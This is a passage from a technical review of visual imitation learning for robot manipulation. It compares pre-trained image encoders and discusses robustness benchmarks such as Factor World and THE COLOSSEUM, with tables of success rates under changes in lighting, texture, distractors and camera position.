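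| Task and variant | Augmentation | Augmentation and pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| MatchRegions, original scene | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| MatchRegions, Colour | 0.53 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| MatchRegions, Shape | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| MatchRegions, Dynamics | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| MoveToRegion, original scene | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| MoveToRegion, Colour | 0.54 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| MoveToRegion, Layout | 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.52 |
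| MoveToRegion, All | 0.28 | 0.42 to 0.50 |

With new colours, all five objectives improved both tasks significantly. In MatchRegions, losses on other variants cancelled the gain, so the average barely moved.

In MoveToRegion, the pre-trained policies scored almost as well on the All variant, which moves and recolours the region at the same time, as they did on Layout alone. Recolouring therefore lowered their scores only slightly even when they had to find the region, whereas the policies without pre-training fell from 0.64 on Layout to 0.28 on All. The lower Layout scores might otherwise suggest that the pre-trained policies drove to a fixed place, as the fixed-view policies in MAGICAL may have done.

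The reason pre-training had this effect is less clear. The variational autoencoder has to preserve colour to reconstruct an image, yet it helped about as much as the other objectives. So the gain may come from something all five objectives share, such as the 150,000 additional frames that the baseline was not trained on. The gain also depended on the training method. With joint training, only SimCLR produced a large gain on the Colour variant of MoveToRegion (0.93 against 0.65), and GAIL did not benefit at all on the Colour variant of MatchRegions.

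### Why an encoder may keep the wrong things

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in how imitation differs from image classification, where the same kind of pre-training works well. In a standard classification dataset, images with different labels look very different. Planes tend to appear with blue sky and metal, and deer with grass and fur. In MAGICAL, the images paired with the demonstrator's "forward" and "left" actions look much alike, and turning the robot a few degrees can change whether it should go left or right. The correct action depends on small local cues that make little difference to the whole image.

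Contrastive objectives such as SimCLR favour the opposite kind of feature. Take a batch of $K$ pairs of matching images $(x_i, y_i)$, and let $f(x_i, y_j)$ measure how similar the representations of two images are. Training increases

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{f(x_i,\,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x_i,\,y_j)}}\right],$$

which is at most $\log K$, or about 5.95 for the batches of 384 used in EIRLI. An encoder comes close to this limit if it uses something that differs in almost every frame. Suppose instead that it recorded only whether an obstacle lay directly ahead, and that this was true in one frame in ten. The value could then be no more than about 0.33. The obstacle may decide whether the player survives, but it contributes little to telling frames apart.

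EIRLI's saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image influences the encoder's output, fit this explanation. In CoinRun, the SimCLR encoder responded mainly to the background. The boundary between background and terrain is easy to detect and shifts quickly as the player moves, so it helps tell frames apart. In finger-spin, where the background hardly changes, the encoder responded mostly to the moving objects.

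These maps are examples and show the encoder before fine-tuning with behavioural cloning, so they do not show that the final policy relied on the background. SimCLR pre-training did not harm the CoinRun test score, which was 6.8 compared with 6.7 for augmentation alone. The maps explain why SimCLR might fail to help, but they are weaker evidence that it creates a shortcut.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the variational autoencoder's representations of seven CoinRun demonstrations. Frames with the same expert action did not form clusters, but frames with similar expected future reward did, probably because reward depends on large features such as being near the far wall. They suggest that methods that learn a reward or value function may benefit more from pre-training than methods that predict actions. GAIL's results do not support this, but the test is indirect because GAIL's discriminator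 is not a true reward function.

### Encoders trained on large image collections

EIRLI's encoders saw only images from the tasks themselves. Another approach is to begin with an encoder trained on a large collection of photographs or videos. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, started with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on the frames of 71 door-opening demonstrations with a self-supervised objective. To choose an action, their robot found the $k$ demonstration frames whose representations were closest to the current one and averaged their actions:

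$$\hat{a} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-d_i} a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-d_i}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to frame $i$ and $a_i$ is the action recorded there. The robot opened doors from the demonstrations in 80% of trials and doors in new scenes in 40%. The strongest baselines managed 53.3% and 3.3%.

This is a large gain, but it can't be attributed to pre-training alone, because baselines such as end-to-end behavioural cloning also started from an ImageNet encoder. The method also assumes that similar images call for similar actions. That may hold for reaching towards a door handle, but EIRLI's diagnosis calls it into question for tasks where a difference of a few degrees determines whether the correct action is left or right.

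*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) tests which pre-trained encoders stay reliable when the scene looks different. The researchers froze 15 encoders and trained a small policy network on each, using ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks from two simulators, FrankaKitchen and Meta-World. After training, they changed the lighting and textures or added one, three or nine distractors.

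Some of the encoders were designed for robot control, such as R3M and VIP, which were trained on Ego4D's first-person videos of people handling objects. In the original scenes, these two comfortably beat the standard encoders. When the scenes were changed visually, however, the best encoder designed for control ranked only seventh. The average success rate with another of these encoders, an early version of MVP, fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. Differences in the amount of training data, the size of the network and the relevance of the images did not explain the ranking.

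Six of the seven most robust encoders were vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT divides an image into patches and computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to the output. In some ViTs, the patches with high weights trace the outline of an object, although nobody trained the network to do this. Burns and colleagues measured this ability on ordinary photographs with the Jaccard index,

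$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ is the area the attention map marks and $B$ is the object's true area. If a map marks 100 pixels, 60 of them on an object that covers 80, the two areas together cover 120 pixels and the index is 0.5.

Among the ViTs, this score had a strong positive correlation with success under visual change. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor a preference for shape over texture predicted robustness, although shape preference looked promising for the older convolutional networks. Success in the original scene roughly predicted robustness, with large exceptions such as the early MVP encoder. The ViTs with the highest Jaccard index also kept the highest success rates as the number of distractors increased, although one might expect a good segmenter to attend to distractors too, since they are also objects.

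The correlation is based on only ten ViTs, which differ in many other ways, so segmentation may not be the cause of the robustness. In a small real-robot test, a robot picked up a screwdriver in 4 of 10 attempts with MoCo-v3, an encoder that segments well, and in none with MVP. The test changed both the direction of the light, which is irrelevant to the task, and the position of the screwdriver, which is relevant. Either change could explain why MVP's policy failed to locate the screwdriver.

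### Choosing what to use

A pre-trained encoder that describes everything in a scene also describes the irrelevant parts. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, argue that robustness depends on what the policy takes from the encoder. They kept 14 encoders frozen and compared the usual summary of the whole image with a small attention layer trained on the demonstrations. If the rows of $F$ are the encoder's local features, such as one row for each image patch, the layer computes

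$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V.$$

The query vector $q$ and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned, and $d_k$ is the length of the query. The softmax turns similarities into weights that add up to 1, so features that do not match the query contribute almost nothing.

On ten Meta-World tasks, this raised mean success in the original scenes only from 63.1% to 66.4%, but with new lighting or table textures it tripled the success rate for several encoders. It did not help with CLIP or a standard supervised ViT. The researchers attribute this to those models' training, which emphasises the image as a whole.

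The real-robot results were more striking. Each row below uses the same frozen encoder with and without the attention layer.

| Task | Summary of whole image, original scene | Summary of whole image, changed scene | Attention layer, original scene | Attention layer, changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a box in a tin | 87.5% | 17.5% | 85% | 75% |
| Pushing an object | 80% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

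In the first task, the attention layer increased retained success from 20% to 88% in a changed scene with up to seven distractors, although the policies with and without it performed almost equally well in the original scene. The pushing result comes from just 26 trials in total.

Tsagkas and colleagues also found that the share of attention on the robot and the task objects correlated with success under visual change (0.81), while the spread of attention correlated negatively (−0.87). Burns and colleagues found a similar result with the Jaccard index, but they measured attention to objects in general rather than to the relevant ones. These correlations cannot show that attention to the relevant objects causes success. Swapping the pooling layer while keeping the encoder fixed is better evidence because it deliberately changes one part of the system.

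The attention layer isn't guaranteed to find the right cue either, because it learns from the same demonstrations as the policy. If the block to push is always red, the layer could learn to look for red things. These tests introduced new lighting, textures and objects, which are diversity shifts. None of them broke a correlation in the training data.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports a similar result for planning with a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. A planner that used DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised ViT, was not robust to new backgrounds or distractors. Adding a second encoder, trained to group situations that are equivalent for control, made the planner robust, and its performance was 3.1% higher under these changes than before them. When the researchers replaced DINOv2 with a visual encoder trained from scratch, performance fell by 29.4%, so the second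 encoder also depended on good pre-trained features.

### Pre-training against training from scratch

Burns et al. and Tsagkas et al. compared pre-trained encoders with one another. They did not test EIRLI's main claim, which concerns the advantage of learned representations over a policy trained from scratch with well-tuned augmentation. Tsagkas et al. cite Hansen et al. (2023), who found that such policies can be competitive with those that use pre-trained encoders.

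In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared visual encoders directly with random initialisation. They trained a small policy on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and varied only the encoder. The table shows average success rates when the encoder was trained along with the rest of the policy.

| Encoder | Random start | Pre-trained start |
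|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, a convolutional network (ImageNet) | 82.1% | 74.5% |
| ViT-S/14, a vision transformer (DINOv2) | 78.1% | 97.0% |

The ViT gained 19 percentage points from pre-training on images unrelated to the tasks, far more than most of the effects of pre-training in EIRLI. The newer evidence goes against EIRLI here, because it shows that an encoder trained on a large and varied image collection can add much more than EIRLI's encoders did, which were trained only on frames from the tasks.

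But pre-training lowered the ResNet's success, and the DINOv2 encoder reached only 77.2% success when frozen. The benefit therefore depended on the kind of pre-training, the architecture and further adaptation to the task. Chen, Yang and colleagues note that without a supervised ViT for comparison, they cannot tell whether DINOv2's objective was essential. They also used only one training seed.

Their explanation supports EIRLI's diagnosis. On the LIBERO suite where the instruction determines the goal, the task could be identified from the pre-trained ResNet's representation with 100% accuracy, yet the policy succeeded only 37% of the time. The representation contained coarse information about what to do but lacked the fine visual detail needed to do it. The researchers measured this detail by predicting actions directly from the representation. The predictions explained 81% of the variance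 in actions with the adapted DINOv2 encoder and 24% with the frozen one.

LIBERO's test scenes resemble its training scenes, so these results show that pre-training can improve a policy, but not that it makes the policy ignore irrelevant features. On RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark, the policy dropped from 75.8% to 73.4% when the scenes were visually randomised. That small drop is not evidence of ignoring irrelevant features either, because the policy had already seen such variation in 25,000 randomised training demonstrations.

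Most of the evidence for pre-training over training from scratch under severe visual changes comes from outside imitation learning. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that pre-trained encoders did much better under such changes than a baseline trained from scratch. Adapting part of the encoder gave the best average performance under the most extreme changes. This suggests that partial adaptation is a compromise between freezing the encoder, which can leave out detail the task needs, and adapting all of it, which may erase some of what it learned from varied images. It is not yet known whether partial adaptation is also best for behavioural cloning.

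### Rankings that change with the test

Later work supports EIRLI's warning that results depend on the benchmark. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) compared pre-trained encoders in several simulators and found that no encoder was best in all of them. R3M did well in SimplerEnv, which imitates real indoor scenes. Meta-World's images are cartoonish, which probably put encoders trained on internet photographs at a disadvantage.

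*Ego Guidance* (2026) trained policies with an auxiliary objective similar to EIRLI's forward dynamics, but had them predict a pre-trained encoder's representation of a future frame. On LIBERO-Plus, a stress test described in a later section, the average success rate was 76.2% with SigLIP2 as the target, 75.6% with Qwen-ViT and 74.9% with DINOv2, but 60.0% with a target designed for reconstructing images. The results also varied with the type of visual change. DINOv2 did best under sensor noise and new object layouts, and Qwen-ViT under new lighting and backgrounds. These figures compare the targets only with one another, so they do not show how much the objective adds to plain imitation. They suggest, however, that part of EIRLI's disappointing result came from objectives that reward reproducing every pixel.

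The answer can depend on how one measures robustness, even in a single test. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) trained policies under normal conditions, then tested them with a bright bulb or distractors added. Policies using the paper's proposed encoder had the highest success rate under every change, but those using the encoder from Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, kept a larger share of their original success under some of them. To use invented numbers, a policy that falls from 80% to 60% retains 75% of its success, while one that falls from 40% to 34% retains 85%. The first policy is still the better choice for getting the task done, even though the second depends less on what changed.

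## Factor World: changing one part of the scene at a time

The tests of pre-trained encoders mostly averaged over several kinds of visual change. Someone about to record more demonstrations needs to know which kind harms performance most, to decide whether to vary the tables, lamps or camera positions. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of each factor separately in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. They used a real robot and Factor World, a set of simulated tasks they built for the purpose.

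Xing, Gupta and colleagues had taken a similar approach in *KitchenShift* (2021), using a simulated kitchen. They trained policies on demonstrations of a multi-stage task and found that small changes to the lighting, the camera view or the orientation of an object made existing methods unreliable. KitchenShift has seven factors, with fewer than ten settings each, and three tasks, according to *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024). Factor World is larger, with 11 factors, over 100 settings for each, and 19 tasks.

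### A robot in an office

The real robot ran a policy with the RT-1 architecture, a transformer that takes a written instruction and the six most recent camera images. Xie and colleagues trained it on more than 115,000 human demonstrations, which covered 13 skills, over 100 objects, three tables and three locations. They tested one skill, picking up a named object, such as a drinks can, from among other objects on a cabinet top.

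The researchers changed the lighting using bright LED lamps with coloured filters. They covered the cabinet top with patterned paper to change the table texture, and covered the wall behind it to change the background. The camera is in the robot's head, so they turned the head to change the camera angle. For each new setting, they ran two trials with each of six objects.

| What changed | New settings | Success rate |
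|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 91.7% |
| Background | 3 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 2 | 83.3% |
| Distractors | 3 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 2 | 45.8% |

The rate for each factor comes from 24 or 36 trials, too few to rank the three mildest changes reliably. The gap between those three and the last two is much larger.

The same patterned paper lowered the robot's success rate by 3 percentage points on the wall and by 39 on the table. The difficulty therefore came from where the pattern was, not from the pattern itself. One possible reason is that the demonstrations included only three tables. Another is that the table surrounds the object the robot has to find, while the wall does not. The test doesn't separate these explanations. Earlier work had found that new kitchen counters caused trouble, but a new counter may differ in height as well as appearance. A height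 difference can't explain the result here, because paper leaves the table's height practically unchanged.

The low score for camera angle is less surprising, because the robot's head never turned in the training data. Camera angle is an irrelevant factor, since turning the camera does not change which movements are correct. But a policy cannot ignore it as it can ignore the colour of a wall. When the camera turns, every object moves in the image, so the policy has to account for the new angle to locate the can.

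### The order of factors in simulation

Factor World extends Meta-World, in which every task takes place at the same table in front of the same background. Its 11 factors are:

- lighting and distractors
- the texture, size, shape and starting position of the objects
- the textures of the table and the background
- the positions of the table and the camera
- the starting pose of the arm.

Xie and colleagues analysed three tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and opening a door. They compared seven of the eleven factors. They randomised the object's starting position in every episode and left out object size, object shape and arm pose.

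Each environment in Factor World assigns a random value to every factor. The researchers trained a small convolutional network by behavioural cloning on demonstrations from 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments. They drew 100 new values for one factor, kept the others as they were in training, and calculated the generalisation gap. The test textures and distractors came from different collections than the training ones, so changes to them were diversity shifts.

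The simulation results broadly matched those from the real robot. New lighting and distractors were among the easier changes, and new table textures and camera positions were among the harder ones. The simulation also included two factors missing from the robot test. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and new table positions were about as hard as new table textures.

Backgrounds were the exception, as they were the easiest change for the real robot but harder than lighting and distractors in simulation. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The robot's demonstrations varied much more in background than in lighting or distractors, whereas each simulated environment adds one new value of every factor. How hard a factor is relative to the others therefore depends partly on how much it varied in training.

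The order also depends on the size of the change. In the comparison, the researchers moved the camera and the table by up to 2.5 centimetres in each direction. When they widened this range in steps to 7.5 centimetres, in both training and testing, the gap roughly doubled. Camera movement and a new wallpaper can't be measured in the same unit, so a designer could change the camera's place in the order by choosing a different range.

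More varied training helped with every factor. As the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100, the largest gap fell from 0.4 to less than 0.1. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same, at 2,000 for the block-to-goal task, so the improvement came from the added variety. Some policies did slightly worse in their training environments as variety increased, which also narrows the gap, but success in the changed environments rose too. Xie and colleagues suggest that a larger network might fit the varied training data better.

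Training on only five environments also creates accidental correlations. If each table texture occurs with only one table position, a policy can use the texture to infer where the table is. A new texture is then unfamiliar and also removes a cue the policy was using. With 100 environments, such pairings are harder to memorise. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from this.

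### Two changes at once

If the effects of different factors combine in complicated ways, testing them separately is of limited use. To check this, Xie and colleagues compared success under two changes, $P_{AB}$, with success under the more harmful of the two alone:

$$\frac{P_{AB} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}.$$

A value of zero means that adding the milder change does no further harm. On the real robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture, 88.9% with a new background and 55.6% with both, so the measure is $(55.6 - 52.8)/52.8$, or about +5%. With a new table texture and new distractors, success was 50.0%, so the measure is about −5%.

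In simulation, 16 of the 21 possible pairs of changes were within 6% of the difficulty of the harder change alone. Some of the other pairs, such as new lighting with new distractors, were easier than the harder change alone. Xie and colleagues conclude that the effects of most pairs do not compound and that researchers can study the factors individually.

The measure is a lenient test of compounding, however. Suppose that two changes act independently, so that each removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. If $P_T$ is success without any change and $B$ is the milder change, then $P_{AB} = P_A P_B / P_T$, and the measure equals

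$$\frac{P_B}{P_T} - 1.$$

If the effects of the two changes were independent, the value for the new background would be $88.9/91.7 - 1$, or −3%. A mild second change therefore gives a value near zero even if its full effect is added to that of the first. For the distractors, the value under independence would be −12%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 46%. The observed rate was 50.0%, but with 36 trials that is a difference of one or two successes.

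Small losses can also accumulate when more than two factors change. The effects of three simultaneous distractions compounded in the Distracting Control Suite, and Pumacay and colleagues report that success fell by more than 75% when they applied several changes at once. Factor World's results for pairs show that the worst single change predicts performance fairly well when only one other factor changes.

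### Crops, encoders and data from other tasks

The real-robot rates above come from a policy trained with two kinds of augmentation. Random crops shift the image slightly, and photometric distortion alters its brightness, contrast and colours. Xie and colleagues also trained policies with only one of these and with neither.

Crops helped with several factors, most of all new camera angles and table textures. The gain on camera angles makes sense because a crop moves everything in the image, much as a small turn of the camera does. The gain on textures surprised the researchers, since a crop does not alter texture. Perhaps crops make it harder for a policy to memorise exact patterns of pixels, but the study does not test this. Photometric distortion helped mainly with textures, as one would expect. In MAGICAL, moving the images had helped behavioural cloning more than recolouring them.

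Pre-trained encoders did less well. In Factor World, the researchers replaced the policy's own visual layers with R3M or with CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. Both performed well in the training environments, but R3M generalised poorly to most factors other than distractors. CLIP generalised about as well as a network trained from scratch, except on new object textures, where it did better. Burns and colleagues later found a similar weakness in R3M. They left out the scanned objects that Factor World uses as distractors because the objects' textures had faulty colours.

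Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, argues from theory that freezing a large pre-trained encoder, or adjusting it only lightly, can reduce the generalisation gap if the policy fits its training data equally well. Because the argument concerns an upper limit on the gap, it does not guarantee that a particular encoder, such as R3M, will do better than training from scratch.

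Demonstrations of other tasks were more useful. Only 35.2% of the real robot's demonstrations, about 40,000, came from the setting where Xie and colleagues tested it. The rest showed tasks such as opening a fridge or operating a cereal dispenser. A policy trained without those demonstrations did about as well in the original scene but worse under all the changes.

That comparison also changes the amount of data, so the researchers trained a third policy on a random sample of the full set, with as many demonstrations as the set from the test setting alone. If the sample was representative, only about 14,000 of its demonstrations came from the test setting. The third policy still performed about as well on most factors as the policy trained only in the test setting. The main exception was new distractors, where the third policy succeeded in 44.4% of trials and the other in 75.0%.

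According to the paper, data from other tasks dramatically improves generalisation. The results support this when the data is added to an existing set. When the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, replacing most of the relevant ones with unrelated ones brought no general improvement, though the loss on most factors was notably small.

### Later tests of the order

Pumacay and colleagues found that distractors, object colour and lighting hurt performance the most in simulation, whereas distractors and lighting were among the milder changes in Factor World.

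Camera position remains difficult for policies trained from a single view. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded in 49 of 50 trials in normal light and 46 of 50 when the light was less than a tenth as bright. When the researchers rotated the camera about 13 degrees, it succeeded in 11 of 50, even though they showed it reference demonstrations from the new angle. The effect depended heavily on the task, with 80% success at sweeping a cylinder and none at pressing a button.

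More varied training data has changed the order. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models in a realistic simulator. The models had trained on recordings from *DROID* (2024), which cover 564 real scenes and 1,417 camera viewpoints. The table shows the success rates of the two strongest models on two simple tasks, both of which involve putting things in a bowl.

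| What changed | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Background | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Position of the external camera | 85.0% | 45.0% |
| Position of the wrist camera | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Position of the objects, within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35.0% |

For $\pi_{0.5}$, a new table texture was no harder than a new background, and moving the external camera did about as much harm as either. Moving the camera on the robot's wrist did much more harm. This fits the explanation Xie and colleagues gave for backgrounds. The training recordings show scenes from many external viewpoints, but a wrist camera normally sits in the same place on every copy of a robot, so its position probably varied little. Both models had trained on the same recordings of this robot, so the difference between them shows that the data is not the only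 influence.

$\pi_{0.5}$ tolerated visual changes but performed poorly overall, completing only 28.0% of trials across RoboLab's 120 tasks in standard surroundings.

### Which demonstrations to record

Based on the camera and table results, Xie and colleagues recommend keeping both positions as constant as possible, and they note that coping with a wider range may require many more examples. Keeping the position constant is reasonable for a camera fixed to the robot, but it does not help if someone later moves the camera, as the 13-degree rotation shows.

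Recording every combination of factors soon becomes impossible, because five factors with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with Factor World, tested whether policies can combine values they have seen only separately. One of its strategies, L, starts from a standard scene and varies one factor at a time. Another, Stair, also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so the demonstrations include more combinations.

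For pairs of factors in Factor World, both strategies made only 20 changes to the scene and came close to the results of recording all 100 combinations. With five factors at once, success was lower and only Stair clearly beat choosing combinations at random, so testing factors in pairs had made the problem look easier than it was.

Gao and colleagues recorded 160 demonstrations for each strategy on a real robot that had to put a fork in a container. They then tested the L policy on 90 scenes that combined two familiar values in a new way.

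| Demonstrations | Successes in 90 scenes |
|---|---|
| One factor varied at a time, plus an existing robot dataset | 59 |
| One factor varied at a time, without the existing dataset | 28 |
| No variation, plus the existing dataset | 22 |

The policy needed both the varied demonstrations and the older data. It did worst when the fork's position and the table's height both changed, succeeding in 2 of 9 scenes. Both are relevant factors, and together they required a grasp that no demonstration contained. In two new kitchens, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the L policy in 24 and the policy without variation in 1. All three were trained with the older data included throughout. On a subset of 27 scenes, a policy with an R3M encoder succeeded twice, one with a VC-1 encoder never succeeded, and one trained from scratch succeeded five times.

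One might also expect the order of difficulty to show where new demonstrations would help most. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, found that it often does not. Their method removes the demonstrations that vary factor $i$, adds them back in steps, and trains and tests a policy at each step. It then fits the curve

$$\hat{\Phi}_i(n) = 1 - a(n + m)^b, \qquad a > 0,\ b < 0,$$

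where $\hat{\Phi}_i(n)$ is the predicted success rate across all the test conditions, $n$ is the number of demonstrations that vary factor $i$, and $m$ is the number of all the others. The slope estimates how much further demonstrations of that kind would help. To save computation, the researchers usually fitted one curve to two factors together.

Zha and colleagues compared ways of choosing 100 extra demonstrations for five simulated tasks. Choosing the factors with the steepest predicted improvement led to an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 58.5% for using all the demonstrations on the factor with the lowest success rate and 55.4% for dividing them equally among the factors. A policy may fail badly under new camera positions but improve little with a few more demonstrations that vary the camera position, while the same number for another factor would help it more. The curves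 used to predict improvement take a lot of work to produce, because each requires several trained policies, and they tested each simulated policy about 4,000 times.

In their real-robot experiments, they did not vary the background at all, because they had found that it made a negligible difference.

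## THE COLOSSEUM: changing objects, surroundings and physics

Factor World's training scenes already varied in every factor, but a researcher with one robot may record every demonstration at the same table under the same lights. THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay et al., 2024) tests how well policies trained on such uniform demonstrations perform when conditions change. It uses 20 tasks from RLBench, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that range from opening a drawer to emptying a dishwasher.

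For each task, a scripted expert produces 100 demonstrations. The positions of the objects vary, and so does the target named in the instruction, but none of the benchmark's own changes appear. The trained policy then gets 25 attempts in the original scene and 25 under each change. These are mostly diversity shifts. The benchmark has 14 factors in four groups:

- the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles
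- the colour, texture and size of the object that receives it
- the surroundings, meaning the colour of the light, the colour and texture of the table, the texture of the walls, distractors and the position of the cameras
- friction and mass.

### A wine bottle and a rack

In one task, the robot has to pick up a wine bottle and put it in a given place on a wooden rack. The last column shows the success rate of RVT, one of the policies Pumacay and colleagues tested.

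| What changed | What the robot should do | RVT's success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60% |
| Bottle colour | Move as before | 72% |
| Bottle size, by up to 15% | Adjust the grasp | 36% |
| Rack colour | Move as before | 40% |
| Rack texture | Move as before | 72% |
| Rack size, by up to 15% | Put the bottle in a slightly different place | 64% |
| Light colour | Move as before | 88% |
| Table colour | Move as before | 88% |
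| Table texture | Move as before | 60% |
| Wall texture | Move as before | 52% |
| Distractors | Move as before, unless one is in the way | 32% |
| Camera position | Move as before, but allow for the new view | 72% |
| All of these | Adjust to the new sizes and view, ignore the rest | 12% |

Object size is relevant because when the benchmark resizes an object, it also moves the points that the expert's gripper passes through. A policy that repeats its old movement may therefore grasp or release the object in the wrong place.

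Each row has only 25 attempts, so the standard error of each rate is up to 10 percentage points. The rise to 88% under new light is therefore weak evidence that the light helped, and the fall to 32% with distractors represents seven more failures.

Friction and mass are missing from the table because the benchmark does not vary them in this task. A heavier bottle might need a firmer grip, but RVT can only open or close the gripper, so it could not grip harder. The benchmark provides little evidence about the effects of physical changes, because Pumacay and colleagues report friction and mass results for just four tasks, and their policies had reasonable success in only two of those. When the robot had to scoop up a cube with a spatula, RVT's success rate fell from 80% to 72% with new friction and to 68% with new mass.

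Colour is also relevant in some of the 20 tasks. In one, the robot has to stack cups on the cup of a named colour, and in another it has to put a square ring on a peg of a named colour.

### Which changes did the most harm

Pumacay and colleagues trained four policies by behavioural cloning. PerAct and RVT are 3D policies, which combine colour images with depth measurements. The other two are 2D policies, which put a small trainable network on top of a frozen image encoder, either R3M or MVP. According to the paper, success fell in relative terms by 30–50% across the factors and by at least 75% when all the changes occurred together. The table gives absolute success rates, averaged over the paper's results for the 20 tasks.

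| What changed | PerAct (3D) | RVT (3D) | MVP (2D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 43.6% | 3.4% |
| Colour of the handled object | 24.0% | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| Light colour | 29.1% | 34.0% | 1.6% |
| Table colour | 30.4% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| Table texture | 23.2% | 45.2% | 1.0% |
| Wall texture | 33.5% | 46.4% | 2.2% |
| Distractors | 27.1% | 18.8% | 3.8% |
| Camera position | 36.3% | 42.2% | 2.6% |
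| Everything | 7.2% | 6.4% | 0.8% |

Changing the camera position made almost no difference to the 3D policies on average, but changing colours or adding distractors hurt their performance considerably. RVT's success rate fell by more than half when distractors were added. Distractors did less harm in Factor World, perhaps because its training scenes included them. PerAct also did badly with new table textures, as the policies in Factor World had.

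Averages hide some large effects. For example, RVT moved a clothes hanger successfully in 80% of attempts in the original scene and in none after the cameras moved. Some changes are also hard to believe, such as PerAct opening the drawer in 28% of attempts with the usual table and in 80% with a recoloured one. Pumacay and colleagues trained each policy only once, so small differences between factors mean little.

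The 2D results are weaker still. R3M succeeded in only 2.9% of attempts in the original scenes and MVP in 3.4%, and each failed completely at 15 of the 20 tasks. This leaves little room to measure a drop, though Pumacay and colleagues conclude that colour, texture and camera position hurt these policies the most. MVP's average success rate stayed almost the same with distractors because two large changes cancelled out: its success at closing a laptop rose from 8% to 40%, while its success at closing a box fell from 40% to 8%. The researchers suggest that MVP's pre-training on cluttered real-world images may explain the relatively stable average, but that average is not good evidence that MVP ignores distractors.

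The fifth system, VoxPoser, did not learn from demonstrations, so it could not pick up shortcuts from them. It uses a large language model to write code that marks where in the scene the gripper should go. VoxPoser slid a block to its target in 76% of attempts in the original scene and in 80% with every change applied at once, but it succeeded at only one other task.

The losses from single changes largely account for the severe loss when everything changes at once, so this result does not contradict Xie and colleagues' finding on pairs of changes. RVT retained 60% of its success with a new object colour, 78% with new light, 69% with a new table colour and 43% with distractors. Multiplying the retained shares for all seven single changes in the table gives 15%, which is also what RVT retained when everything changed. For PerAct, the product is 28%, but it retained 21%. The product leaves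 out the changes of size and receiving object, which could explain some of the difference.

### Why 3D policies tolerate a moved camera

PerAct and RVT do not have to learn to ignore the camera's position, because a calculation removes most of its effect before the policy receives its input. Suppose a point on the bottle appears at pixel $(u, v)$, and the camera measures its depth as $d$. Its position relative to the robot is

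$$P = R\,\bigl(d\,K^{-1}\,[u, v, 1]^{\top}\bigr) + t,$$

where $K$ describes the lens, $R$ is the camera's orientation and $t$ is its position. When the camera moves, $u$, $v$, $d$, $R$ and $t$ all change, but $P$ stays the same.

PerAct sorts these points into a grid of a million cubes, each one centimetre wide, and predicts which cube the gripper should move to next. RVT uses the points to render the scene from fixed virtual cameras. Both keep the colour of each point, so a recoloured bottle still gives them unfamiliar input. Moving the real camera can also hide part of the scene.

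The calculation requires accurate values of $R$ and $t$. In their real-robot tests, Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated the camera after each move, so the policy had these values. If someone knocks the camera and nobody recalibrates it, the calculated positions will be wrong.

THE COLOSSEUM does not show how much of the 3D policies' advantage comes from depth. The 2D policies also used frozen encoders and predicted actions in a different form, and either difference could explain their poor results. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which a robot opens a simulated cabinet door. The scores below show how far the robot opened the door, as a percentage of how far the expert did.

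| Policy | Input | Fixed cameras | Randomly placed cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Images | 56.1 | 33.2 |
| ACT | Images | 58.9 | 39.2 |
| DP3 | Points in space, without images | 50.9 | 43.9 |
| VGP | Images, with each patch's position relative to the robot | 69.1 | 64.4 |
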